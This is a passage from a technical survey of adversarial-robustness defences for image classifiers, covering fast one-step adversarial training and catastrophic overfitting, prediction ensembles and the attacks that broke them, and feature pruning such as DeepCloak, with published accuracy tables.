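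A defence that stops only transfer attacks needs an unusually narrow threat model. The attacker can know the network's design and training procedure, but cannot know its weights or query it. If queries return confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to an image, then run R+FGSM. The defence also depends on transfer attacks not getting much better, but they did within three years.

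### One-step training with a random start

The repair that Tramèr and colleagues had tried on MNIST turned out to need different settings. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, started from a uniformly random point anywhere in the budget and took one step of 1.25 times epsilon, clipped back into range. This is the standard adversarial training loop with K = 1 and a step of 10/255. They tested it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with 50-step PGD and ten restarts:

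| Training attack | Step | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| One step from a random point | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step from a random point | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step from a random point | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, seven steps | 2/255 | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Ten MNIST networks trained on R+FGSM with different random seeds averaged 34.6% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 36 points, so success depended largely on the seed. Networks trained with the new settings averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

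Wong and colleagues reached 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 83 hours for Mądry and colleagues' full training run on the same hardware. Most of the speedup came from a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. With both changes, seven-step PGD training reached 45% in 17 minutes, so using one step instead of seven sped up training by less than a factor of three.

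### Catastrophic overfitting

Each 0.0% row comes from a network that became moderately robust, then lost all its robustness within an epoch or two. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting, which is much more sudden than robust overfitting.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed a ResNet-18 through a collapse around epoch 23 of plain FGSM training:

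| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment is the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point η within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big]$$

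A value of 1 means that the loss is linear near the image and FGSM finds the worst perturbation. After the collapse, the gradient at the image contained almost no information about the gradient nearby. The network had reached the degenerate minimum partway through training.

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by showing the network more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running ten-step PGD training with every pixel value changed by the maximum allowed amount. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for normal PGD training, so variety wasn't necessary.

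A simpler explanation is that a random start followed by clipping produces shorter perturbations, with a typical change of about 7/255 per value instead of 8/255, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. With early stopping, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for FGSM with a random start.

The random start therefore delays the problem without removing it. On CIFAR-10 it worked up to a perturbation size of 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. On the SVHN house numbers it failed by 8/255. Longer training is also risky, since *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that the random start only moved the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

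Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that even a network with one convolutional layer and four filters can collapse when trained with perturbations of 10/255. One filter became an edge detector that greatly amplified pixel noise, and deleting it raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they couldn't find a similar filter that explained the collapse.

Other explanations have followed. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links the collapse to the loss of features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern planted in its training images. These explanations may describe different aspects of the same failure, and researchers haven't agreed on a cause.

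### Detecting and preventing the collapse

After each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on a single training batch. If accuracy suddenly dropped, they stopped training and went back to the last good version of the model. This recovered 38.9% robust accuracy for plain FGSM, but clean accuracy fell from 85.2% to 71.1% because training ended early.

To prevent the collapse, Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss, a method they called GradAlign. These are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 without early stopping, averaged over five runs, with the same budget in training and testing:

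| Training method | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with a random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| PGD, two steps | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| PGD, two steps, with GradAlign | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| PGD, ten steps | 50.0% | 33.2% |

GradAlign roughly tripled FGSM's training time. Two-step PGD needs only about 1.4 times as many forward passes as FGSM, so it is the better choice at 8/255. At 16/255, two-step PGD's results varied by 14 points between runs, which suggests that some runs collapsed. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, GradAlign kept 44.5% accuracy and the random start kept 42.8%, so neither result came mainly from masked gradients.

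Remedies that need less computation change the single step's starting point or size. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes N-FGSM, which uses more noise and omits the clipping. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* starts from perturbations saved earlier in training, and *SORA* lists methods that adapt the step size to each image. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead lets the collapse happen, then runs a few batches of PGD training to recover.

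One-step training is useful for quick experiments at 8/255 or below, if the trainer uses PGD to check for collapse. Multi-step training is safer for larger perturbations or a final model.

### Where varied sources still help

Training on adversarial examples from several networks can still help against an attacker who has similar data but not the defender's weights. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested this on five deepfake detectors, which classify pictures of faces as real or artificial. They used FGSM, PGD and FPBA, all at 9/255. FPBA also alters an image's frequency patterns. Adversarial examples made up a fifth of each training set.

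The detectors trained on one dataset, FaceForensics++. The table shows how often attacks made on a different detector succeeded on that dataset and on another, Celeb-DF-V2:

| Adversarial examples in training | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 55.8% |
| PGD, made on the detector's own design | 34.2% | 59.9% |
| PGD, made on several designs | 14.4% | 54.1% |
| All three attacks, own design | 20.1% | 60.8% |
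| All three attacks, all designs | 6.2% | 57.0% |

Within one dataset, training on examples from several designs more than halved the attack success rate compared with training on PGD examples from one design. The 6.2% success rate overstates the protection, though, because the test examples came from the same three attacks and the same undefended detectors as the training examples. In a harder test that left one attack out of training, PGD still succeeded 39.5% of the time against detectors trained on FGSM and FPBA examples from their own design, down from 89.8% without adversarial training. No test used the retrained detectors' own gradients to attack them, so the results don't measure white-box robustness.

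On the second dataset, attacks succeeded slightly more often against detectors with the most varied adversarial training than against detectors with none. Some of those successes are probably ordinary mistakes, since the detectors were also much worse at classifying that dataset's unmodified images. A defender whose images will come from a new source can't count on this kind of training to help.

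A defender can also make transfer harder without using adversarial examples, but this may help other attackers. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, varied ordinary training settings on CIFAR-10 and attacked the networks at 8/255. Their transfer attack used ten source networks, and their query attack was Square Attack with 500 queries. For a single ResNet-18, the accuracies were:

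| Training | Clean | Under transfer attack | Under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| Best combination of settings | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

Training with a low learning rate makes the network's loss curve more sharply around each image. Its gradients are then less similar to those of the attacker's networks, so fewer adversarial examples transfer. But smaller perturbations are enough to fool it, and a query attack can find them. A white-box attacker can also run Square Attack, so the low-rate network's white-box accuracy on the same images can't exceed 13%.

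Tuning gave a better compromise between robustness to the two attacks and needed far less computation than adversarial training, which takes up to 40 GPU hours per model. But adversarial training was 18 points better against the transfer attack and 38 points better against the query attack, and its clean accuracy was one point lower.

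## Combining several models into one prediction

A prediction ensemble runs each image through several models, called members, and combines their outputs into one answer, unlike ensemble adversarial training. Designers hope a perturbation that fools one member won't fool the others. Transfer attacks are a reason to doubt this, because they work only when separately trained networks share weaknesses.

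The designer first has to decide how to combine the M members:

| Rule | Answer | Network runs per prediction | What a white-box attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | The class with the highest mean probability or logit | M | Takes the gradient of the whole average |
| Vote | The class that most members choose | M | Attacks members one at a time, since a vote has no gradient |
| Random draw | The answer of one member, picked afresh each time | 1 | Looks for a perturbation that fools as many members as possible |

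The same rules work when the ensemble members are copies of one network with different parts pruned or different noise added. "Ensemble everything everywhere" uses a more elaborate alternative called CrossMax.

The designer must also choose whether to train the members separately or jointly against attacks on the combined prediction. Many methods add a diversity term that lowers the training loss when members differ from one another.

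### What diverse gradients can do

A linear example shows how much diversity could help. Suppose M linear classifiers all give an image the same score, and a positive score means the right answer. Their weight lists w₁ to w_M have the same l2 length, and any two are orthogonal, meaning that their dot product is zero. Averaging leaves the score unchanged and gives the ensemble the weights w̄, the mean of the members' weights. The most an attacker can take off the averaged score is

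$$\varepsilon\,\|\bar w\|_2 = \frac{\varepsilon\,\|w_1\|_2}{\sqrt{M}} \;\;(\text{l2}), \qquad \varepsilon\,\|\bar w\|_1 \;\;(\text{l-infinity})$$

Orthogonality fixes the l2 figure, which falls by the square root of M. It doesn't fix the l-infinity figure, which depends on how the weights overlap. The table gives two designs with four members and 3,072 pixel values, attacked with an l2 budget of 0.5 or an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Each entry is the drop in score that the attacker can cause:

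| Members' weights | l2, one member | l2, average | l-infinity, one member | l-infinity, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each member uses its own quarter of the pixel values, with weights of size 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Each member uses every pixel value, with weights of size 0.01 and orthogonal sign patterns | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.36 |

An l2 attacker has to divide one limited total distance among the ensemble's members, whereas an l-infinity attacker can change every pixel value by the full 8/255. If the four members use disjoint pixels, the l-infinity attacker can attack them all at full strength at once, and averaging doesn't help.

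In the second design, the members use the same pixels, but the attack's best direction for a pixel value can differ between members. If all combinations of four signs are equally common, this direction is the same for all four members at an eighth of the pixel values, the same for three at half of them, and evenly split at the rest. In these three cases, the averaged weight is 1, ½ and 0 times its original size, so the attack keeps 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.375 of its effect. Other sets of four orthogonal sign patterns give between 0.25 and 0.5.

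A score of 0.5 would therefore survive in the second design but not in the first, although the gradients are orthogonal in both. A defence against l-infinity attacks needs members whose gradients have different signs at each pixel, and orthogonality alone doesn't guarantee this. Deep networks add another difficulty because their gradients can differ at the original image but align a short distance away.

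### Training members to differ

Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2019, changes what the members consider the second-best answer. Write p_m for member m's class probabilities, p̄ for their average, and p̃_m for the member's probabilities on the wrong classes only, scaled to length 1. The training loss is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{CE}\big(p_m(x), y\big) \;-\; \alpha\, H\big(\bar p(x)\big) \;-\; \beta \log \mathrm{Vol}^2\big(\tilde p_1,\dots,\tilde p_M\big)$$

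H is the entropy, which is high when the averaged prediction spreads over many classes. Vol is the volume that the scaled lists span. For a picture of a cat, two members span no volume if both assign all their non-cat probability to "dog", and the maximum if one assigns it all to "dog" and the other to "frog".

Suppose an attacker lowers the probability of "cat" to 40% in each of three models, and each model gives the other 60% to a different wrong class. Every model is now wrong, but the average still gives "cat" 40% and each wrong class only 20%, so the combined prediction is still correct. This protection disappears if the attacker can push all three models towards the same wrong class.

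Kariyappa and Qureshi's gradient alignment loss (GAL), also from 2019, acts on the gradients directly:

$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\Big(\cos\big(\nabla_x L_a,\; \nabla_x L_b\big)\Big)$$

L_a is member a's loss, and the sum covers every pair of members. GAL is a smooth approximation of the highest cosine similarity between any two members' gradients, and it is added to the usual cross-entropy loss during training. In the linear example, GAL would be the same for both designs, even though only one of them resists l-infinity attacks.

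Transferability reduced smooth training (TRS) also penalises similar gradients, and adds a penalty on large gradients anywhere near the image. The added penalty addresses gradients that differ only at the original image. The TRS paper proves that keeping attacks from transferring easily between models requires both different gradients and smooth models.

DVERGE slightly perturbs a picture of, say, a horse until one member's internal features for it match those for a picture of a ship. It then trains the other members to label the result "horse", so that they learn to ignore the non-robust features that fooled the first. Deng and Mu's interactive global adversarial training (iGAT) instead starts with examples that are hard for the whole ensemble. It divides these among the members using a probabilistic rule and adds a penalty that targets each member's worst weaknesses.

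Members of an ensemble can resist adversarial examples made against one another and still be vulnerable to attacks on themselves. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, tested sets of three small networks trained with ADP, DVERGE and TRS. Each DVERGE member kept about 87% accuracy on examples made against the others but failed completely on examples made against itself. None of the ADP or TRS members was robust to attacks on itself either. A white-box attacker can attack all the members together, so their resistance to one another's examples doesn't show that the ensemble is robust.

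### Three ensembles that failed

ADP was one of three prediction ensembles among the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020. Its designers had reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 0.01, about a third of the usual budget. Nothing in its loss seemed likely to mask gradients, so the attackers mainly ran the existing attack properly:

| Change to the attack, added to those above | Accuracy |
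|---|---|
| Original attack, 10 steps of a tenth of epsilon | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs on each image | 7% |
| A different attack, B&B, on the remaining images | 5% |
| B&B repeated a few times | 0% |

Ten steps of a tenth of epsilon each are together too short to cross the allowed range. The Brendel and Bethge (B&B) attack works in the opposite direction to PGD. It starts from a badly distorted image that the model misclassifies, then moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original image.

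The original results contained warning signs. At a perturbation size of 0.02, the ensemble scored 30.4%, more than the 27.8% of a leading adversarially trained model. The ensemble's designers didn't comment on this. They had used many attacks, but three were closely related, so if one failed to converge, the others probably would too.

The second ensemble was based on error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can repair mistakes. Each class gets a string of zeros and ones, and each member learns to predict one position in the string. The ensemble predicts the class whose string is closest to the members' outputs. Each member learns a different way of dividing the classes into two groups, so the members should make different mistakes.

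Its designers reported 57% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. A working attack could not leave accuracy that high at 0.5, because an epsilon of 0.5 is enough to turn any image plain grey. The designers had cited the drop in accuracy as epsilon grew as evidence against gradient masking, but the code that merged the members' outputs was masking the gradients. It applied a sigmoid (a function that squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1), a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm in turn, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and switched to a margin-based loss, which cut accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each wrong class in turn, with five random starts per class, and accuracy fell below 5%.

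EMPIR, the third ensemble, takes a majority vote among one ordinary network and two that store their weights and activations with two to four bits. The attackers averaged the three members' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the average, which reduced accuracy to 1.5% at 0.031. The attack worked even though this loss isn't consistent, since fooling two members is enough to win the vote while the average also depends on the third.

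### Adversarially trained members

Combining networks that are already robust works better. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, averaged the probabilities of large WideResNets and trained them jointly. At each update they ran seven attack steps against the average, then adjusted all the members to lower the average's loss on both the clean and the attacked images. They relied on different random starting weights for diversity and added no diversity term. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with each model taken from its best point in training:

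| Model | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks, ordinary training | 95% | 38% | 2% |
| One network, adversarial training | 84% | 45% | 44% |
| One wider network, about the size of two | 85% | 47% | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | not reported | not reported | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained jointly | 87% | 52% | 52% |

The undefended pair shows how easily a short attack can make an ensemble look more robust than it is. Among the robust models, combining separately trained networks did no better than using one wider network, while joint training gained five points.

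An ensemble of four jointly trained networks kept 49.7% accuracy under the strongest attack in the study, compared with 43.9% for its best member alone and 23.7% for its worst. The members had come to depend on one another. The worst classified only 49% of clean images correctly, while the ensemble classified 87.6% correctly. A designer therefore can't expect one member of a jointly trained ensemble to work well alone.

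Grefenstette and colleagues also checked whether the softmax inside each member was hiding gradients. They attacked the members' logits directly, and separately tested a version of the ensemble that averages logits without a softmax. That version kept 48.7% accuracy, so masking probably explains little of the result. But the four-member ensemble had scored 52% under 20-step PGD, the same as the pair, and they didn't report results for the stronger attack on the pair. The five-point gain from joint training might therefore shrink under a better attack, such as AutoAttack, which didn't yet exist.

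A newer method makes the members take account of one another's mistakes. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, trained three small ResNet-20 networks, a, b and c, on examples made against their average. If b and c disagree about an image, a has the deciding say, so the method pays more attention to that image when it trains a. It adds this term to a's loss:

$$\mu\, e^{\mu\,|p_b(y) - p_c(y)|}\;\big\|f_a(x') - f_a(x)\big\|^2$$

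Here x′ is the attacked image, f_a is a's output, and p_b(y) and p_c(y) are the probabilities that b and c give the true class on x′. With μ at 5, a disagreement of 0.8 multiplies the penalty by about 55, while one of 0.1 multiplies it by only 1.6. A similar term for clean images protects accuracy on them.

Collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT) reached 51.75% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 85.7% on clean images. In the same comparison, DVERGE reached 44.3% under AutoAttack, TRS 39.1%, ADP 36.1% and GAL 34.7%. ADP scores much higher here than against the attacks by Tramèr and colleagues because these versions of the older methods included adversarial training.

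Most of the gain doesn't come from the collaboration, though, as the results of adding one part at a time show:

| Training of the three networks | Clean | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Joint adversarial training only | 85.5% | 56.4% |
| With an equal penalty on every image | 83.1% | 59.7% |
| With the penalty weighted by disagreement | 84.0% | 60.5% |
| Full method, with the clean-image term | 85.7% | 59.3% |

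The weighting adds less than a point. Joint training without a diversity term scored higher under PGD than any of the older diversity methods in the comparison. Differences in optimisers and training length could explain part of that gap, but the result gives a designer little reason to start with a diversity term.

The 51.75% also calls for caution. It is 7.5 points below the PGD figure, and Li and colleagues found that raising μ improved accuracy under weaker attacks while slightly lowering it under stronger ones. This pattern can be an early sign of gradient masking. In a second experiment, GAL and TRS each have the same five scores for two different ensembles, probably because of a copying error. AutoAttack is designed for logits, so anyone repeating the test on averaged probabilities should attack the members' logits as well.

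### Voting

Averaging can produce an ensemble weaker than its best members when the members differ in strength. In *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) combined three networks trained separately with PGD, TRADES and MART, a method related to TRADES that considers whether the network classifies each image correctly. Their individual accuracies under AutoAttack were 46.9%, 54.1% and 54.9% respectively. Adding their logits gave an ensemble with 51.9% accuracy, lower than two of its members.

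The PGD network weakened the sum because its large wrong scores outweighed the other networks' correct ones. On the images that the attacker made against the sum, the TRADES and MART networks were still right about 66% of the time, but the PGD network was right only 49%. A vote limits this damage because each member counts once, however confident it is.

To test a vote properly, Devvrit and colleagues designed an attack that works on the weakest member at each step:

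1. Run the image through every member, and stop if the majority is already wrong.
2. Among the members that are still right, find the one that gives the true class the lowest probability.
3. Take one small attack step against that member.
4. Repeat until the majority is wrong or the steps run out.

The small steps can come from any gradient-based attack. The table compares AutoAttack used this way with AutoAttack run on the summed logits, the usual stand-in for a vote, at a budget of 0.03:

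| Voting members | Attack on summed logits | Attack on the weakest member |
|---|---|---|
| Three TRADES networks | 58.9% | 54.9% |
| Two TRADES, one PGD | 65.0% | 56.0% |
| One each of TRADES, MART and PGD | 65.2% | 57.3% |

The usual attack would have overstated the mixed ensemble's robustness by eight points. Under the better attack, an ensemble of three networks trained the same way gained less than a point over a single one of them, while the mixed ensemble beat its best member by 2.4 points. The gain came from mixing training methods, even though the PGD network is much weaker than the TRADES network it replaced.

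The similarity between perturbations made against different networks supports this explanation. Perturbations made against two TRADES networks had a cosine similarity of 0.49, compared with 0.20 for those made against a TRADES network and a PGD network. Averaging may be the better rule if all the members are trained with the same method. Three TRADES networks kept 56.4% accuracy when their logits were added.

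The best of 35 trios drawn from a pool of seven methods scored 59.8%, against 57.6% for its strongest member. The true gain is probably a little smaller, because this trio was picked for its high score. Attacking all 35 trios takes a lot of computation, so Devvrit and colleagues suggest making adversarial examples against each single network and counting how many of them each trio classifies correctly by majority vote. The winning trio was always among the top three on this count.

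### Drawing one member at random

A vote or an average of five networks takes five times as much computation per prediction as one network. Drawing one member at random avoids this, and an attacker can't know in advance which member will answer. Robust accuracy then means the expected accuracy under the most harmful single perturbation:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m\, \mathbf{1}\big[f_m(x+\delta) = y\big]$$

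Here α_m is the probability of drawing member m, and the bracket counts 1 if that member answers correctly and 0 otherwise.

In 2020 Pinot and colleagues proposed boosted adversarial training (BAT), which trains one network adversarially and a second on examples made against the first. For each prediction, the defence picks one network at random, choosing the first about 90% of the time. They tested it with adaptive PGD, which uses the EOT technique of following the gradient of the expected loss. With only two networks, the attacker can compute this expectation exactly. Against this attack, the ensemble was about 15 points more robust than a single network.

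The expected loss is the wrong objective here, as an invented example shows. An attacker can move one pixel value up or down by epsilon, and the defence draws member A or B with equal probability. A positive score is a right answer:

| Perturbation | A's score | B's score | Expected loss | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Down by epsilon | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0% |
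| Up by epsilon | −0.02 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 50% |

Adaptive PGD lowers the pixel value because B's score changes more steeply, and it ends at a point where both members classify correctly. The only successful attack lowers the expected loss, so more steps or restarts won't find it. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that adaptive PGD can miss adversarial examples even when every member is linear. On a real ensemble, ten random restarts slightly weakened the attack because they selected for a higher expected loss.

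Their own attack, ARC (attacking randomised ensembles of classifiers), works on the members in turn and counts errors directly:

1. Start with the member that the defence draws most often.
2. Treat that member as linear near the current image, and find its nearest boundary with another class.
3. Add a push towards that boundary to the perturbation found so far, and scale the result to fit the budget.
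4. Keep the new perturbation only if the ensemble's expected accuracy hasn't risen.
5. Do the same for the remaining members, then repeat the whole round.

For linear members, ARC always finds an adversarial example if all members are right at first and one exists. The results for two-member BAT ensembles on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were:

| Network | One network, PGD | Ensemble, adaptive PGD | Ensemble, ARC |
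|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
| VGG-16 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 42.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |

When ARC attacks both models, the single ResNet-20 keeps 42.4% accuracy and the ensemble 40.7%, so the random draw loses less than two points. The ensemble appears three to six points worse when the single network is attacked with PGD instead, partly because ARC is slightly stronger than PGD even against a single model. BAT's second member has no robustness to attacks on itself, so drawing it even 10% of the time makes the ensemble less robust.

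A tester could have caught the error with arithmetic. If an attacker ignores the second network and runs ordinary PGD on the first, the ensemble's accuracy is at most 0.9 × 45.7% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 51%, so a result of 61.1% from a supposedly stronger attack can't be right.

Diversity training makes the problem worse because it gives the members opposing gradients, which partly cancel in the expected loss. A random draw among three DVERGE networks scored 43.4% under adaptive PGD, about the same as an adversarially trained network, but only 14.9% under ARC.

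### When a random draw helps

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a random draw between two networks beats both of them. Let η₁ and η₂ be the networks' error rates under attack. Let R be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either network but has no single perturbation that fools both. The random draw helps if and only if

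$$R > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$$

The best choice is then to draw each network half the time, which gives an error rate of

$$\eta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - R)$$

If both networks fail on 50% of attacked images and R is 10%, the ensemble fails on 45%. If the condition doesn't hold, the better network alone does at least as well as any random mixture. A 90:10 split can therefore never be the only best choice, although BAT's designers found it optimal. BAT's second network fails on every attacked image, so with ResNet-20s R would have to exceed 42% for mixing to help, which is unlikely when attacks transfer between networks.

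With more members, the error rate can't exceed that of the worst member. For M equally robust members, each with error rate η, it lies between η/M and η. Averaging doesn't guarantee this. If three networks each fail on a different 10% of images, and the failing network is always the most confident, their average could fail on 30%.

The theory suggests training members that are about equally robust but that no single perturbation can fool together. BARRE, a method from the same paper, trains the first network in the usual adversarial way. Each later network starts from the previous one's weights and trains on examples made against the whole ensemble, including itself. The method also recalculates the drawing probabilities as training goes on. These are accuracies under ARC on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

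| Network and number of members | One network | Draw from separately trained members | Draw from BARRE members |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, five | 42.0% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| MobileNetV1, five | 46.2% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-18, four | 48.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |

The gains are modest, and most of them come from choosing at random among ordinary adversarially trained networks that differ only in their random starting weights. BARRE adds another 0.3 to 1.6 points.

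Expected accuracy also reflects only one try by the attacker. If a perturbation fools one of five members, each equally likely to be drawn, an attacker who submits the same image ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Drawing a member at random is therefore a poor choice where attackers can retry freely and need only one success.

### Shared weaknesses

R measures how separate two networks' weaknesses are. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to larger groups. It counts the fewest perturbations of an image that together fool a chosen share of the models, then divides by the number of models. A value near zero means that one perturbation fools nearly all of them. Finding the exact count is computationally hard, so the paper uses a greedy search that looks for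 a perturbation that fools as many models as possible, sets those models aside and repeats on the rest.

One study compared three groups of classifiers for handwritten digits. The first group's networks differed only in their random starting weights. The second group's also differed in training data and settings, and the third group's differed in architecture as well. The third group needed the largest number of separate l-infinity attacks, and its lead was clearest at the small budget of 0.05.

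In another test, the researchers further trained 20 networks from the most varied group on 240,000 digits labelled by one teacher network. The number of attacks needed to fool 85% of the networks fell substantially, but attacks on single networks succeeded about as often as before, so testing each network alone would miss the change. The same happened when eight language models were fine-tuned on one teacher's outputs. The average number of attacks needed to break all eight fell from 5.4 to 4.1.

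These experiments treat the models as separate targets and don't combine their predictions, so they don't show how much robustness an ensemble would lose. They suggest that varying the architecture and training data helps more than varying the random seed, and that an ensemble's members shouldn't all learn from the same teacher model. Devvrit and colleagues' results suggest the same for varying training methods.

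### One larger model instead

An ensemble of four networks should be compared with one network that takes as much computation, not with one of its own members. The 2018 results favoured the ensemble, since two jointly trained networks beat a single wider one by five points. Dbouk and Shanbhag's figures from 2023 don't. Their averaged ensembles come from MRBoost, a method that trains members one after another to enlarge the ensemble's margin. Computation is in millions of floating-point operations per prediction, and robust accuracy is under ARC:

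| Classifier | Computation | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-20 | 81 | 73.2% | 42.0% |
| Four ResNet-20s, one drawn at random (BARRE) | 81 | 76.0% | 46.4% |
| Four ResNet-20s, averaged (MRBoost) | 324 | 77.0% | 46.3% |
| One MobileNetV1 | 312 | 79.0% | 46.2% |
| Four MobileNetV1s, averaged (MRBoost) | 1,200 | 80.1% | 49.4% |
| One ResNet-18 | 1,100 | 81.0% | 48.7% |

Four averaged ResNet-20s are as robust as one MobileNetV1, which takes slightly less computation and is two points more accurate on clean images. At the next size up, the ensemble is 0.7 points more robust than the single network but 0.9 points less accurate on clean images. The two studies disagree partly because the 2018 study widened one architecture, while the 2023 study switched to a different and possibly more efficient one, as a designer could.

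Neither study used generated training images, which have helped far more than any ensemble here. Li and colleagues didn't compare CEAT with a larger single network, so its 51.75% doesn't show whether combining models works better than enlarging one.

Drawing one network at random takes less computation than the other ways of combining models. BARRE matches the averaged ResNet-20s with a quarter of the work per prediction, though the designer still has to train and store all four networks. This could suit a small device with spare memory and a slow processor, if attackers can't keep retrying. A vote makes most sense for someone who already has several robust networks trained by different methods, because it needs no further training and gained two to four points in Devvrit and colleagues' tests.

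## Pruning features, activations and weights

Pruning sets parts of a network to zero. Designers hope to remove the parts that an attacker exploits and keep those that identify the image. The word covers three procedures, which need different tests:

| Procedure | What becomes zero | Time of choice | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature masking | Chosen internal features, the same ones for every image | Before deployment | DeepCloak, Adversarial Neural Pruning |
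| Activation dropping | Some of a layer's outputs, depending on the image or on chance | At each prediction | Stochastic activation pruning, k-winners-take-all |
| Weight pruning | Connections between neurons | Before deployment | HYDRA, HARP, S2AP |

### When removing features helps

Suppose a linear classifier uses ten strong features and 1,000 weak ones, and an attacker can move each feature by up to 8/255. Each strong feature has a weight of 1 and an average value of 0.1 in favour of the right class. Each weak feature has a weight of 0.1 and an average value of 0.01.

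| Features kept | Average score | Largest drop | Score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 | 8/255 × (10 + 100) = 3.45 | −1.45 |
| Strong only | 1.0 | 8/255 × 10 = 0.31 | 0.69 |

The weak features supply half of the score and 91% of the attacker's power. They are non-robust features, useful on clean images but easy to reverse. Removing them makes the average image robust but halves the clean score, so the classifier will probably make more mistakes on unusual images.

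The example gives a simple rule. After the worst attack, a feature with a positive weight w and an average value μ contributes

$$w\,(\mu - \varepsilon)$$

to the score, so it is worth keeping if μ is larger than ε, whatever its weight. The right features to prune therefore depend on the budget. At 2/255, or about 0.008, the weak features are worth keeping. The full classifier has 1.14 left after the attack, and the pruned one only 0.92.

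Deep networks are harder to prune usefully because the budget limits changes to pixels, not to internal features. Suppose each strong feature is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, with weights of size 0.01. The attacker can then move it by 0.96, almost ten times its average value. One perturbation may not move all ten features that far, but moving them by an average of 0.1 each is enough to cancel the score. Masking the weak features doesn't prevent this. The attacker can also compute new gradients after the designer has pruned the network, so the features that moved most under the old attack may not be the ones that matter under the next.

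### DeepCloak

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *DeepCloak*, described one of the simplest feature masks. It needs no retraining:

1. Make an adversarial example from each training image.
2. Run both images through the network and record how much each feature changes in the layer just before the final classification.
3. Add up each feature's changes over all the images.
4. Set the features with the largest totals to zero for every future image.

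The experiments used CIFAR-10 and a 164-layer ResNet with 256 features in that layer. The attack was FGSM with an epsilon of 10, which only makes sense on the 0–255 scale.

| Features masked | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.3% | 29.6% |
| 1% | 93.7% | 39.2% |
| 2% | 91.3% | 42.3% |
| 4% | 89.5% | 41.5% |
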